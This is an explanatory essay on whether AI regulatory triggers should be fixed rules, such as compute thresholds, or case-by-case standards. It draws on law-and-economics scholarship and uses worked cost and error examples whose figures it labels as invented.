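# Rules versus standards in designing triggers for AI regulation

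## What a regulatory trigger does, and how rules differ from standards

A regulatory trigger is the legal condition that brings an AI model, or the company that developed it, under a set of special duties. Lawmakers who want extra safeguards for the most dangerous models rarely want to impose them on every developer, so they need a test to determine who is covered. The usual test so far is an amount of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 530,000 such chips for a week.

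The European Union's AI Act has a trigger of this kind. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the US threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Companies training models above it had to tell the government about the training run, describe how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and share the results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave.

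In both cases the trigger is the number, and crossing it imposes the duties. The two are easy to confuse in argument. Heim and Koessler split the design of such a law into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what metric picks those models out, at what value the risk begins, and what to require above it. The trigger covers only the metric and the value. They advise that a crude metric should set off duties that are provisional and cheap to comply with, and that, other things equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold.

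The EU sets a lower threshold than the United States and attaches heavier duties to it. That is not necessarily a mistake, since the two governments may have wanted different amounts of oversight. But judging whether 10^25 is "too low" requires knowing what developers of harmless models must do when they exceed it. If the same threshold needlessly covers fifty models, the burden is small when each developer only has to send a letter to a regulator, but large when each has to obtain a licence before release.

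### Rules and standards

A town that wants safe roads can post a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, or it can tell people to drive reasonably. The posted limit is a rule: a legal command whose content the lawmaker settles before people act. "Drive reasonably" is a standard: a command that gets its content only when someone, usually a police officer or a judge, applies it to a particular drive. The AI counterparts are "more than 10^26 operations" and "high-impact capabilities", the phrase at the centre of the EU's systemic-risk category. (A standard in this sense has nothing to do with the technical standards that engineering bodies publish, which often contain very exact rules.)

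The definition by timing comes from the law-and-economics literature, above all from Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which also compares the costs of writing and applying rules and standards. His later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), gives an example from water pollution. A regulator can list the hazardous substances that nobody may release, or can simply forbid releasing hazardous substances and leave courts to decide afterwards which ones count.

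Whether a law is a rule or a standard is a matter of degree, and depends on how much of its content people can know in advance, whatever the wording. Kaplow imagines a law on "hazardous substances" where everyone knows the courts will rely on a recent government study of how dangerous each substance is. Companies can look up the answer, so he would treat the law as essentially a rule.

Under the same test, an apparent rule can turn out to be a standard. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation regulators, who want the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. A legislature could write a similar figure for the chance that a model helps someone carry out a major cyberattack. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, as Koessler and colleagues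 stress. A developer would find out which side of the line it was on only when an official accepted or rejected its estimate, so the threshold would be a standard even though it is stated as a number.

### Timing, detail and decision-maker

Many writers distinguish rules from standards by more than timing. In antitrust law, Crane's *Rules Versus Standards in Antitrust Adjudication* describes rules as commands fixed beforehand that depend on few factors, and standards as commands applied afterwards that depend on many. Crane adds that a move towards standards shifts decisions down the legal hierarchy, to juries, trial courts and agencies. These features may well go together in antitrust, but someone designing a trigger can choose separately when its content is settled, how detailed it is, and who settles it.

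A rule can be very complicated. One example is California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) sets out its text. The final version covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices on the day training began. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set new compute thresholds, with the old ones staying in force if it did not. This test was still a rule because a developer could work through it before spending anything.

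A standard can be as short as "drive reasonably", and applying it can be just as simple. Rules can be subtler than standards, although people tend to assume the reverse because a judge applying a standard may consider everything. Kaplow points out that considering everything would take almost unlimited time and money, which no legal system spends. Tax codes and safety regulations draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked, in general terms, what tax or precautions seemed right. An official deciding whether a model "poses a serious risk" may in practice look at only two or three facts.

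The choice of decision-maker is also separate from the choice between a rule and a standard. SB 1047 divided one rule among three decision-makers. The legislature fixed the cost floor, which only a new statute could have changed, the agency would have set the later compute figures, and the developer would have assessed the cost. In the EU, the Commission may make a rule by amending the 10^25 figure, and may also apply a standard by designating a single model after weighing a list of criteria. Leaving the decision to the regulator therefore doesn't determine whether developers can know in advance if the trigger will cover them. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which applies this literature to advanced AI, accordingly addresses how specific requirements should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary standards separately.

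| Trigger | When it gets its content | How detailed it is | Who supplies the content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Drive reasonably" | When a case comes up | One word | Police and courts |
| Interim figures in Executive Order 14110 | In advance | Two numbers, one for general models and one for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The President, until the Commerce Department wrote its own conditions |
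| SB 1047, final text | In advance | Compute, cost, fine-tuning and dates | Legislature, state agency and developer |
| EU designation of a single model | When the Commission decides | Seven criteria | The European Commission |

### Proxies, misses and false alarms

Speed is a proxy for dangerous driving, something easy to measure that stands in for what lawmakers want to prevent. It matches danger only loosely. A driver doing 45 past a school in thick fog is dangerous but within the limit, while one doing 60 on an empty road at dawn breaks the limit but probably endangers nobody. A trigger is underinclusive when it leaves out cases that its purpose would cover (misses), and overinclusive when it takes in cases that its purpose would not cover (false alarms). Most triggers, including the speed limit, are both underinclusive and overinclusive.

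A low compute threshold may be overinclusive and a high one underinclusive, as Heim and Koessler note, so moving the number trades one kind of error for the other. Lawmakers can also change the structure of the test, as they did with SB 1047. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* models reasonably expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. The second condition kept the test from becoming underinclusive as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train strong models. The final version instead required *both* more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the cost condition kept the test from becoming overinclusive as the price of compute fell.

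Training compute is an indirect measure of harm. According to Heim and Koessler, it correlates with loss (the model's error in predicting data), loss correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the errors build up. As a hypothetical example, if each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk in a simple linear model would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

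Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability, mostly because it doesn't reflect how the developer used the operations. The known relation between compute and loss holds for a given design and training method, so a team with a better method gets a more capable model from the same amount of compute. Compute also doesn't reflect the subject matter of the training data. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, even though fine-tuning usually takes only around 1% of the original compute. Capability also doesn't improve smoothly as loss falls. On some tasks performance got worse for a while as models grew, and on others it seems to improve in jumps.

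A developer can also get better results from a finished model by using more computation during inference, when the model produces its answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute regimes and found that all attach duties to training compute and none to inference compute.

A model's risk depends on the world around it as well as on its capabilities. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and could also help terrorists develop toxins. The danger depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared, and tests of the model alone can't measure any of these.

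Researchers disagree about how much this undermines compute triggers. Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls the relation between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concludes that hard-coded thresholds are likely to fail. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude proxy, but argue that it can still pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that regulators can know the compute figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the figure should be used for. Part of it is also factual, because Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and the growth of inference-time methods makes that forecast less secure than it was in 2024.

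The type of model also matters. A general-purpose model learns from broad data and can do many kinds of task, as the models behind chatbots do. A specialised model serves a narrow domain, such as protein or DNA sequences. Heim and Koessler's argument covers only general-purpose models, and there is no reason to expect the same number to indicate the same danger in a model of DNA. Apparently for this reason, Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The EU's systemic-risk category covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes purely specialised models of any size.

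### Three candidate triggers

Lawmakers have three main options for a trigger. The first is a fixed threshold, usually for compute but sometimes for cost or company size. The second is a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do whose result determines whether duties apply. The third is regulator discretion, where an official body reviews a particular model or developer and decides whether to cover it.

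Regulators have mostly based triggers on compute, while developers have based theirs on capabilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define capability levels at which stronger security and deployment controls begin. These policies govern how a developer treats its own models. Whether a legislature could use the same tests to decide what the law covers is a harder question, because developers would then have a reason to want low scores.

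A fixed figure is a rule and pure discretion is a standard, but a capability evaluation can be either. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* distinguishes definitions that give specific, objective criteria from definitions that describe an ability in general terms and leave its assessment to later interpreters. A statute covering any model that correctly answers 80% of a named set of virology questions, under stated test conditions, would be a rule, and a developer could run the test itself. Besides its compute figures, Executive Order 14110 had a broad definition that covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". That is a standard, since somebody has to decide which performance is high and which risk is serious. The May 2024 text of SB 1047 fell between the two, because it named a reference point, a model trained with 10^26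 operations in 2024, but specified only "commonly used" benchmarks for the comparison.

A small but dangerous model is the hard case for all three. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that a compute line works only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and whatever people can train below the line stays harmless. A specialised model could break the second assumption even if its developer made no attempt to evade the line.

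A trigger that tests for general ability instead of counting operations can also miss dangerous systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which defines its own scope by general capability, acknowledges that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on general benchmarks. Lowering a compute threshold far enough to cover such systems would quickly produce false alarms. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute that harmful campaigns using small models would need with the compute used by ordinary academic and business workloads. A single biomedical research experiment used enough compute to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, so a limit low enough to stop such a campaign would also have stopped the experiment.

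## Choosing between a rule fixed in advance and a judgment made later

Under a rule, lawmakers decide once, in advance, which models are dangerous enough to need special duties, whereas a standard leaves developers, regulators and courts to decide this for each borderline model. Kaplow's 1992 article compares the costs of the two approaches, and much of the later literature builds on or disputes that comparison.

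### The costs of making, learning and applying the law

Rules usually take more work to make. Before enacting "more than 10^26 operations", a legislature has to study how compute relates to danger and choose a figure, whereas "poses a serious risk" takes little more than drafting. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, notes that lawmakers setting a speed limit must consider a driver doing 75 miles an hour in dry weather, another doing the same in rain, and the other cases they can foresee. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, add that a whole legislature must bargain to agree on something precise. This is a reason to expect that an agency could write a detailed trigger with less work than a parliament.

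Finding out what a standard requires usually takes more work than finding out what a rule requires. Under a compute threshold, a developer has to count its planned operations, while under a "serious risk" standard it has to test the model, hire lawyers and guess how the regulator will read the results. Every developer near the line has to do this work, including those whose models turn out to be exempt. But Korobkin mentions that a standard referring to common practice in a trade can be easier to learn than a complicated rule, because people in the trade already know the practice. A trigger that referred to industry practice on dangerous capabilities would have this advantage only once the industry had settled on a practice.

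Standards also cost more to apply. A regulator can resolve a dispute over a compute figure by checking the count, but in a dispute over "serious risk" it must establish the facts and then decide whether they amount to such a risk. Korobkin adds that clear rules should lead to fewer disputes, since two sides that can both predict the outcome have little reason to pay for a hearing.

Lawmakers do the work of making a rule once, however many people it governs, whereas people have to work out what a standard requires and how it applies in every case. Rules are therefore better suited to cases that arise often. The cases also have to be similar, because otherwise lawmakers need many separate rules, each of which takes work to write and covers few cases. Speeding suits a rule because millions of drivers use much the same roads every day. For something that happens twice in a decade, and differently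 each time, lawmakers would do better to set a standard and leave the detailed judgment until a case arises.

General-purpose models are similar enough to make a rule easier to write, while specialised models vary more from field to field. On this point, Kaplow's reasoning supports a rule for general-purpose models and a standard for specialised ones, at least until some type of specialised model becomes common.

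Kaplow's other main argument is that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A three-person company may well look up a number in a statute, but it probably won't spend half a million dollars to predict what a regulator will think.

### How many models justify a rule

The cost comparison gives a break-even number of cases, n*, above which a rule is cheaper overall:

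n* = (extra cost of making the rule) / (saving per case in learning and applying it)

A "case" here is any model, over the life of the rule, whose developer has to find out whether the trigger covers it. This includes models that turn out to fall below the threshold.

The following figures are invented, and serve only to show the method. Suppose a rule costs $20 million to make and a standard costs $2 million. Finding out whether the trigger covers a model costs $0.01 million under the rule and $0.5 million under the standard. One model in ten leads to a dispute, which costs $0.05 million under the rule and $1 million under the standard. Then:

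- extra cost of making the rule: $20m − $2m = $18m
- saving in learning, per model: $0.5m − $0.01m = $0.49m
- saving in disputes, per model: 0.1 × ($1m − $0.05m) = $0.095m
- n* = 18 / (0.49 + 0.095) = 18 / 0.585, or about 31 models

The rule costs less than a standard if lawmakers expect more than 31 models to come near the threshold before the rule needs replacing. That number is based on invented inputs, and changing one of them alone shifts it considerably.

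| Change to one input | Saving per model | Break-even number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0.585m | 31 |
| Learning the standard costs $0.1m, not $0.5m | $0.185m | 97 |
| Half of all models lead to a dispute, not one in ten | $0.965m | 19 |
| The rule costs $5m to make, not $20m | $0.585m | 5 |
| The rule costs $40m to make, not $20m | $0.585m | 65 |

Lower learning costs account for over four-fifths of the saving in the original example, and those costs fall on developers. A finance ministry that counted only public money would weigh the $18 million against savings on disputes alone. Even if the public paid all dispute costs, a rule would have to cover about 190 models before it saved public money. Governments therefore have a budgetary reason to prefer vague triggers, even when clear ones would cost less overall.

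The calculation also assumes that the hundredth model costs as much to judge as the first, but precedent can make later judgments cheaper. Korobkin's example is a law requiring landlords to provide "habitable" flats. Once courts treat a flat without heating as uninhabitable simply because an earlier court did, the standard works partly as a rule. Suppose a regulator's decisions on its first ten models settled the meaning of "serious risk" for all later ones. The extra cost to developers and officials of using a standard would then be only 10 × $0.585 million, or $5.85 million. That is less than the $18 million saved by making a standard instead of a rule, so the rule would never pay for itself, however many models followed. This result requires the regulator to publish its reasons and later models to resemble the first ten.

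Eric Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* restates Kaplow's model according to who finds out what the law requires. If everybody does, the calculation above is about right. If people look up rules but don't investigate standards, which is plausible for small developers, a rule doesn't save them the $0.5 million because they would never have spent it. The saving falls to $0.085 million per model (the $0.095 million in disputes, less the $0.01 million that developers now spend looking up the rule), and the break-even number rises to about 212. But the calculation then leaves out a benefit of the rule, because informed developers take better precautions. Preventing a single serious accident could easily be worth more than $18 million.

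Posner doubts that lawmakers can use the model at all. They would need to know the chance of an accident when people are informed and when they aren't, the expected harm, the price of legal advice and several other quantities. A study thorough enough to supply all of these would also show what the best rule is, and the legislature should then simply enact it. A narrower study also has a cost, so the legislature would first have to study whether to commission it, and so on without end. He observes that legislatures mostly copy earlier laws, sometimes from abroad.

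This is a good objection to any claim that a particular trigger is optimal, but it matters less when the model is used more roughly. Posner partly accepts that use when he says that models can draw attention to things lawmakers should take into account. Someone designing a trigger often needs to know only whether the relevant number of AI models is closer to 5 or to 500, and it is easier to count developers than to find out how dangerous their models are. The calculation can also account for copying, which makes a rule cheap. If a rule costs $5 million, the break-even number is about five. However, a legislature may copy a figure chosen for lighter or heavier duties than its own.

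### How much detail, and for how long

Lawmakers who set a trigger in advance still have to choose how detailed to make it. Ehrlich and Posner argued that a more precise law is easier to predict and costs less to enforce, but takes more work to write, fits some cases badly and goes out of date sooner.

Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) proposed judging a rule by its transparency, accessibility and congruence. A transparent rule uses words that mean the same thing to everyone it governs. An accessible rule is easy for people to apply to their own situation. A congruent rule covers the cases that its purpose calls for. Diver's example is the question of when airline pilots must stop flying. Compulsory retirement at sixty is transparent and accessible, but it grounds some healthy pilots and lets some unfit ones keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose an "unreasonable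 risk" of an accident is more congruent, but people will disagree about what it means. A long table combining factors such as age, experience, eyesight and blood pressure could be transparent and congruent but very laborious to use.

AI triggers face much the same trade-off. A compute figure resembles the retirement age: it is transparent and accessible, but its congruence is doubtful. "Poses a serious risk" resembles the ban on risky pilots. A schedule of required test scores for biology, cyberattacks and other fields would resemble the table. It might separate dangerous models from harmless ones better than a compute figure does, but a small developer may not have the staff or expertise to run the tests. The most congruent rule could therefore be least accessible to small developers, who already have the most trouble with standards.

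Diver's tests describe a rule at one moment, but AI changes quickly. Korobkin uses "chronological heterogeneity" for the general problem that the right answer to identical facts changes over time. A safety device may be too expensive to justify one year and cheap enough the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers from installing it then needs rewriting, while a standard requiring all cost-justified precautions still works. *On the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* (Fon and Parisi, 2004), written with the codification of European private law in mind, includes obsolescence in a formal model of how detailed laws should be. Detailed law loses its value sooner in a field that changes faster, so it makes sense to write less detail into it.

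The break-even calculation can also include the cost of updates. Suppose the $20 million rule needs a $5 million update in each of the next four years, and the standard needs none. The rule then costs $38 million more than the standard over five years, and the break-even number is 65 models, or 13 a year. Without the updates, it would be about six a year.

Fast change also weakens the case for standards, because it makes a regulator's past decisions a less useful guide to its next one. If the regulator exempted a model last year, a developer with a similar model today can't be sure of the same result, because people may have found new ways to get more out of such models. Precedent makes standards easier to learn over time, but in a field like AI it may never have long enough to do so. The case for a standard is strongest when the right line keeps moving but informed people can agree at any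 given moment on where it is, and in AI the line seems to be moving without that agreement.

### How developers respond to an unclear trigger

Uncertainty about where a legal line lies adds expense and also changes how people behave. Craswell and Calfee, in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), showed that it can lead people to take too little care or too much. People who might escape a penalty for breaking the law have less reason to be careful, but people also have a reason to do more than the law requires if that reduces their chance of a penalty.

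Suppose, again with invented figures, that complying with the duties costs a developer $5 million. If it doesn't comply and the regulator later decides that the trigger covered its model, it is fined $10 million. The developer will comply if it thinks the chance of that decision is above 50%. A developer that has a harmless model and sees a 60% chance therefore spends $5 million needlessly, while one that has a dangerous model and sees a 40% chance does nothing. A $50 million fine would lower the cut-off to 10%, so the developers of most dangerous models would comply, but so would the developers of many harmless ones. Under a clear trigger, the chance is close to either zero or one, so the $10 million fine is enough to get the right behaviour from developers of both kinds of model.

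That assumes the developer can pay. A company with $4 million in assets can lose at most $4 million, so the fine never gives it a reason to spend $5 million on safeguards. A clear rule doesn't solve this, because the company can understand the rule and still ignore it. The regulator would need some way to stop it from releasing the model. Large companies can pose the same problem. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, point out that the threat of a lawsuit doesn't adequately restrain a bank if its failure could do more damage than it could pay for. A large AI developer whose model contributed to a catastrophe would be in the same position. So for the worst harms, officials have to decide before a model's release whether it is covered, using either a rule or a standard.

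Korobkin revised the economic account to allow for predictable errors of judgment. Economists generally expect people who dislike risk to stay well clear of an uncertain line, which would make vague triggers deter too much. But people also tend to read ambiguous evidence in their own favour. In experiments he cites, people who played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit thought the same facts supported their own side. A developer judging whether its own model poses a "serious risk" will probably lean towards no. Korobkin doesn't claim to know which effect is larger. For AI, this bias is more worrying than excess caution, because a developer that wrongly thinks itself exempt may never come to the regulator's attention.

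People who know that an event happened overestimate how predictable it was, and psychologists have found this hindsight bias hard to remove even in trained decision-makers. A court that judges a developer after an accident will therefore tend to find that the danger was obvious. This is an argument against leaving the meaning of "serious risk" to lawsuits. It is a much weaker argument against a regulator that decides before anything has gone wrong, and barely one against a compute threshold, because the amount of compute used is the same whatever happens afterwards.

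Rules can mislead people too. If the law prohibits noise above 100 decibels, even considerate neighbours may think that 99 is acceptable, because they take the limit as a statement of what the community expects. Developers below a compute threshold might similarly treat their exemption as an official finding that their models are safe, although the lawmakers may have meant only that such models are rarely worth checking.

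### What a regulator can learn by waiting

Kotowski and colleagues model a regulator that can learn from how companies behave while it waits, which the regulator in Kaplow's model doesn't do. Each company knows how much a safeguard would cost it, but the regulator doesn't. The safeguard's benefit to the public is greater than its cost to a low-cost company but less than its cost to a high-cost one, so the regulator wants only low-cost companies to adopt it. But it has to impose the same requirement on all of them.

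A regulator that makes a rule in advance must guess what share of companies can install the safeguard at low cost. Suppose the safeguard brings a public benefit of $10 million per company and costs $4 million at low-cost companies and $20 million at the rest (these figures are also invented). If p is the share of low-cost companies, requiring the safeguard is worthwhile when 10 > 4p + 20(1 − p), or when p is above 0.625. A regulator that uses a standard tells companies only to take due care, watches what they do and then sets the requirement. If many install the safeguard early, the regulator can infer that costs are mostly low. But some companies do too much at the start, and others have to add the safeguard later at extra expense. Standards therefore do better when the regulator is very uncertain and late changes are cheap.

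The result depends on how many companies there are. If there are many small ones, none can influence the requirement by its own conduct, and the regulator can usually learn something from them. A single large company will behave strategically. Suppose a safeguard with a $10 million benefit would cost the company $4 million to install at the start but $12 million once its system is running. The company leaves it out, and the regulator, as the company expected, decides not to insist because the cost now exceeds the benefit. A rule announced beforehand would have led the company to install the safeguard for $4 million. Kotowski and colleagues describe this as a credibility problem for strict standards.

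The argument fits AI duties fairly directly, since a few large developers account for much of the activity at the frontier, and security measures are easier to build in from the start than to add later. It needs some adapting for triggers, where the most important private information is how capable the model is. The developer can influence the regulator's decision by controlling what the regulator sees and when. If a developer presents its model as ordinary until thousands of businesses depend on it, a regulator may hesitate to impose duties that would interrupt the service. Some steps also can't be reversed, so a decision that a developer must protect its model's weights is useless if the developer has already published them.

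Two assumptions limit how far the model applies here. Kotowski and colleagues assume perfect enforcement, so nobody evades a rule, and they require uniform treatment, whereas a regulator with a designation power can treat each developer separately. Imperfect enforcement would weaken their case for rules. Separate treatment might make strategic behaviour worse, because each developer would bargain over its own case.

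### Vague duties and clear triggers

In *From Principles to Rules*, a paper published by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), Schuett and colleagues recommend starting AI regulation with broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, rather than specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. They think specific rules give more certainty and are easier to enforce, but quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking, where a company satisfies the wording without making anything safer. Principles are harder to enforce, but they suit a regulator that isn't yet sure what developers should do.

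The paper advises policymakers to begin with high-level principles, have regulators closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. As knowledge improves, the requirements should probably become more specific. The right level of detail may differ between requirements, so the paper considers nine safety practices separately, including model evaluations, security controls and vulnerability reporting. For each practice, it discusses the most detailed requirement that would be appropriate and who should specify it.

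All nine are things a developer must do once the law covers it. The advice doesn't automatically extend to deciding which developers the law covers. How far it extends depends on whether the paper's stated assumptions also hold for triggers. One assumption is that people understand the risks poorly and the risks are changing fast. This holds for triggers too, and is a good reason not to write a permanent number into a statute. Another assumption is that many safety practices are still immature. That matters for a trigger based on capability evaluations, which depends on the quality of the tests, but hardly matters for one based on compute, because counting operations isn't a safety practice.

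A further assumption is that frontier developers are best placed to invent better safety measures, but this one doesn't apply to triggers. It makes sense to let a developer choose how to secure its model, since it knows its own systems and may find a cheaper or better method. Letting it decide whether the law applies to it has no similar benefit. The developer still has the best information, but it has a reason to conclude that it is exempt, in addition to the bias that Korobkin describes.

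Close oversight also requires the regulator to know whom to oversee. A broad duty to be "safe and secure" can work if officials are in regular contact with each developer and can object when its measures look inadequate. If the trigger is as vague as the duty, officials may spend their time arguing about which developers are covered, and the developers they most need to meet may never contact them. Principle-based duties therefore seem to increase the value of a clear trigger. They also reduce the burden when the trigger covers a harmless model, because its developer can meet a general duty of care with modest measures, whereas a detailed checklist would cost it as much as any other developer.

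The reverse arrangement, with a vague trigger and exact duties, looks worse on both counts. Developers would be unsure whether they had to do anything, and those that wrongly thought they were exempt would miss every duty.

### Where the factors conflict

Korobkin concluded that neither the economic nor the behavioural analysis gives lawmakers a formula for choosing, and that they have to weigh the factors case by case. For AI, the factors conflict most sharply over the number of developers. A few large developers produce few cases, which favours a standard in Kaplow's analysis. But each of them can manipulate a standard, which favours a rule in the analysis by Kotowski and colleagues. Both arguments reverse when there are many small developers.

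If only ten models from large developers come near the line, a rule costs about $12 million more than a standard on the invented figures above ($18 million to make, less $5.85 million saved). That is small next to the cost of training such models, since SB 1047 would have covered only those costing more than $100 million. For large developers, then, administrative cost should count for little, and the choice should depend mainly on strategic behaviour and on the harm from misses and false alarms. For a small developer, the cost of learning what a standard requires may exceed its entire budget, so a simple line that lets most small developers see that they are exempt is very valuable. A regulator that watches many small companies learns mostly about the cost of safeguards, which is more useful for setting duties than for deciding who is covered.

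Rapid change is a reason to decide late, when more is known, while the risk of irreversible harm is a reason to decide early. A judgment made after the law is passed but before any damage occurs can ease this conflict. A regulator that examines a finished model before release is applying a standard, and it can use evidence that nobody had when the legislature voted. This approach avoids most of the hindsight problem and doesn't rely on a developer's ability to pay for a disaster. However, it can force developers to adjust late, since they may learn only after training that they needed stronger security during it.

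A regulator can examine a model before release only if it knows that the model exists. A duty to notify the regulator needs its own trigger, and a vague one would leave each developer to decide whether its model was serious enough to report. For this trigger, nearly every factor favours a rule with a numerical threshold. Many developers have to consult it, the duty is easy to meet, and a mistake in setting the threshold usually leads only to an unnecessary notification. But if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, its developer has no duty to notify the regulator.

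## Weighing missed dangers against needless coverage

Lowering a compute threshold exchanges misses for false alarms. Lawmakers can judge whether the exchange is worthwhile by treating the trigger as a test that sorts models, much as a blood test sorts patients, and adding up what its mistakes cost:

expected loss = (misses × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm)

The loss is "expected" because nobody knows beforehand exactly which models are dangerous, so the counts are estimates.

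A false alarm burdens a developer with duties its model didn't need and takes up officials' time. The think tank Center for Data Innovation, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), calls the developer's burden a "compliance tax". The loss from a miss is the harm that the duties would have prevented, which can be much less than the harm the model could do. If a disaster would cost $10 billion and the duties would cut its probability from 3% to 2%, missing that model causes an expected loss of $100 million. If the duties would make no difference, missing the model causes no loss, however dangerous it is.

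Whether leaving a model out counts as a miss depends on the law's purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises policymakers to start from thresholds that match their intent. Suppose a model has very many commercial users but is useless for hacking. A law against AI-assisted cyberattacks should leave it out, but a law about society's dependence on a few systems would miss one of its main targets by doing so.

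The formula also treats each model as either dangerous or harmless, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that most risks vary continuously. A fuller calculation would give each model its own weight, but simple counts are enough to compare designs.

### Four designs compared

All the figures in this example are invented. A country has 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous.

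| Training compute | Models | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 40 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 160 | 4 | 156 | 2.5% |
| Below 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 6 | 794 | 0.75% |

The legislature can set the threshold at 10^26 or 10^25. It can also add a second test based on training domain, such as whether the developer trained the model mainly on biological sequences. The domain test flags 30 of the 800 smallest models, including five of the six dangerous ones, and none of the 160 in the middle band. A miss counts as 100 units of loss, and a false alarm counts as 1 unit if the duties are light and 5 if they are heavy.

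| Design | Models covered | Misses | False alarms | Loss, light duties | Loss, heavy duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line at 10^26 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 1,030 | 1,150 |
| Line at 10^25 | 200 | 6 | 186 | 786 | 1,530 |
| Line at 10^26 plus domain test | 70 | 5 | 55 | 555 | 775 |
| Line at 10^25 plus domain test | 230 | 1 | 211 | 311 | 1,155 |

In the first row, for example, the light-duty loss is (10 × 100) + (30 × 1) = 1,030.

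Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 prevents four misses and creates 156 false alarms. Some tradeoff of this kind is unavoidable with a single measure, because the lower threshold covers every model the higher one does, plus others that are either dangerous models caught or harmless ones covered needlessly. No change to the threshold can therefore reduce both misses and false alarms.

The example assumes that dangerous models become rarer as compute falls. A critic cited in *Beyond Training* says that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. If the critic is right, the middle band could have a higher share of dangerous models than the top band. A legislature could then cover the middle band only by also covering the less dangerous top band, so no compute threshold would sort the models efficiently.

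### Matching the line to the weight of the duties

With light duties, the lower compute line has a loss of 786, compared with 1,030 for the higher line. With heavy duties, the lower line has the larger loss, 1,530 compared with 1,150, even though the models and their dangers are the same. The lower line prevents four more misses but adds 156 false alarms, so it is the better choice only if the loss from a miss is more than 39 times the loss from a false alarm. That ratio is 100 under the light duties and 20 under the heavy ones.

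Equivalently, covering an additional group of models is worthwhile when the dangerous share of that group is above F / (M + F), where M is the loss from a miss and F is the loss from a false alarm. This threshold is about 1% with light duties and 4.8% with heavy ones. The middle band's share is 2.5%, so covering it is worthwhile with light duties but not with heavy ones.

A lower line should be judged by the share of dangerous models among those it adds. Of the 200 models above 10^25, 14 are dangerous, but the higher line already covered ten of them, so the lower line adds only four. A regulator that counted all 14 would get a share of 7% and might conclude that the lower line was justified even with heavy duties.

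Heim and Koessler likewise advise that stricter duties call for a higher threshold, other things equal. The qualification matters because stricter duties may also prevent more harm. If the heavy duties were five times as effective as the light ones, the loss from a miss would be 500 instead of 100, the ratio would return to 100, and the lower threshold would again be better. A higher threshold makes sense when stricter duties raise costs for harmless developers by a larger proportion than they raise the harm prevented from dangerous models.

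A law can also set different thresholds for different duties. California's SB 53, as the Center for Data Innovation describes it, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. This spares smaller companies with safe models the cost of complying with those rules. But revenue doesn't measure danger, so a smaller company's dangerous model is exempt from them too.

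### Adding a test of a different trait

Lowering the compute line from 10^26 to 10^25 adds 39 harmless models for every dangerous one, while keeping the line at 10^26 and adding the domain test adds only five. The domain test option also misses fewer dangerous models in total (five instead of six) and covers fewer harmless ones (55 instead of 186), so the legislature can prefer it without knowing how harmful either kind of error is.

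*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that thresholds combining compute with evaluation results may achieve a Pareto improvement, a change that improves one thing without making another worse. Either evaluation results or training domain can help because each carries information about danger that the compute figure lacks, so a second test that flagged mostly the largest models would add very little.

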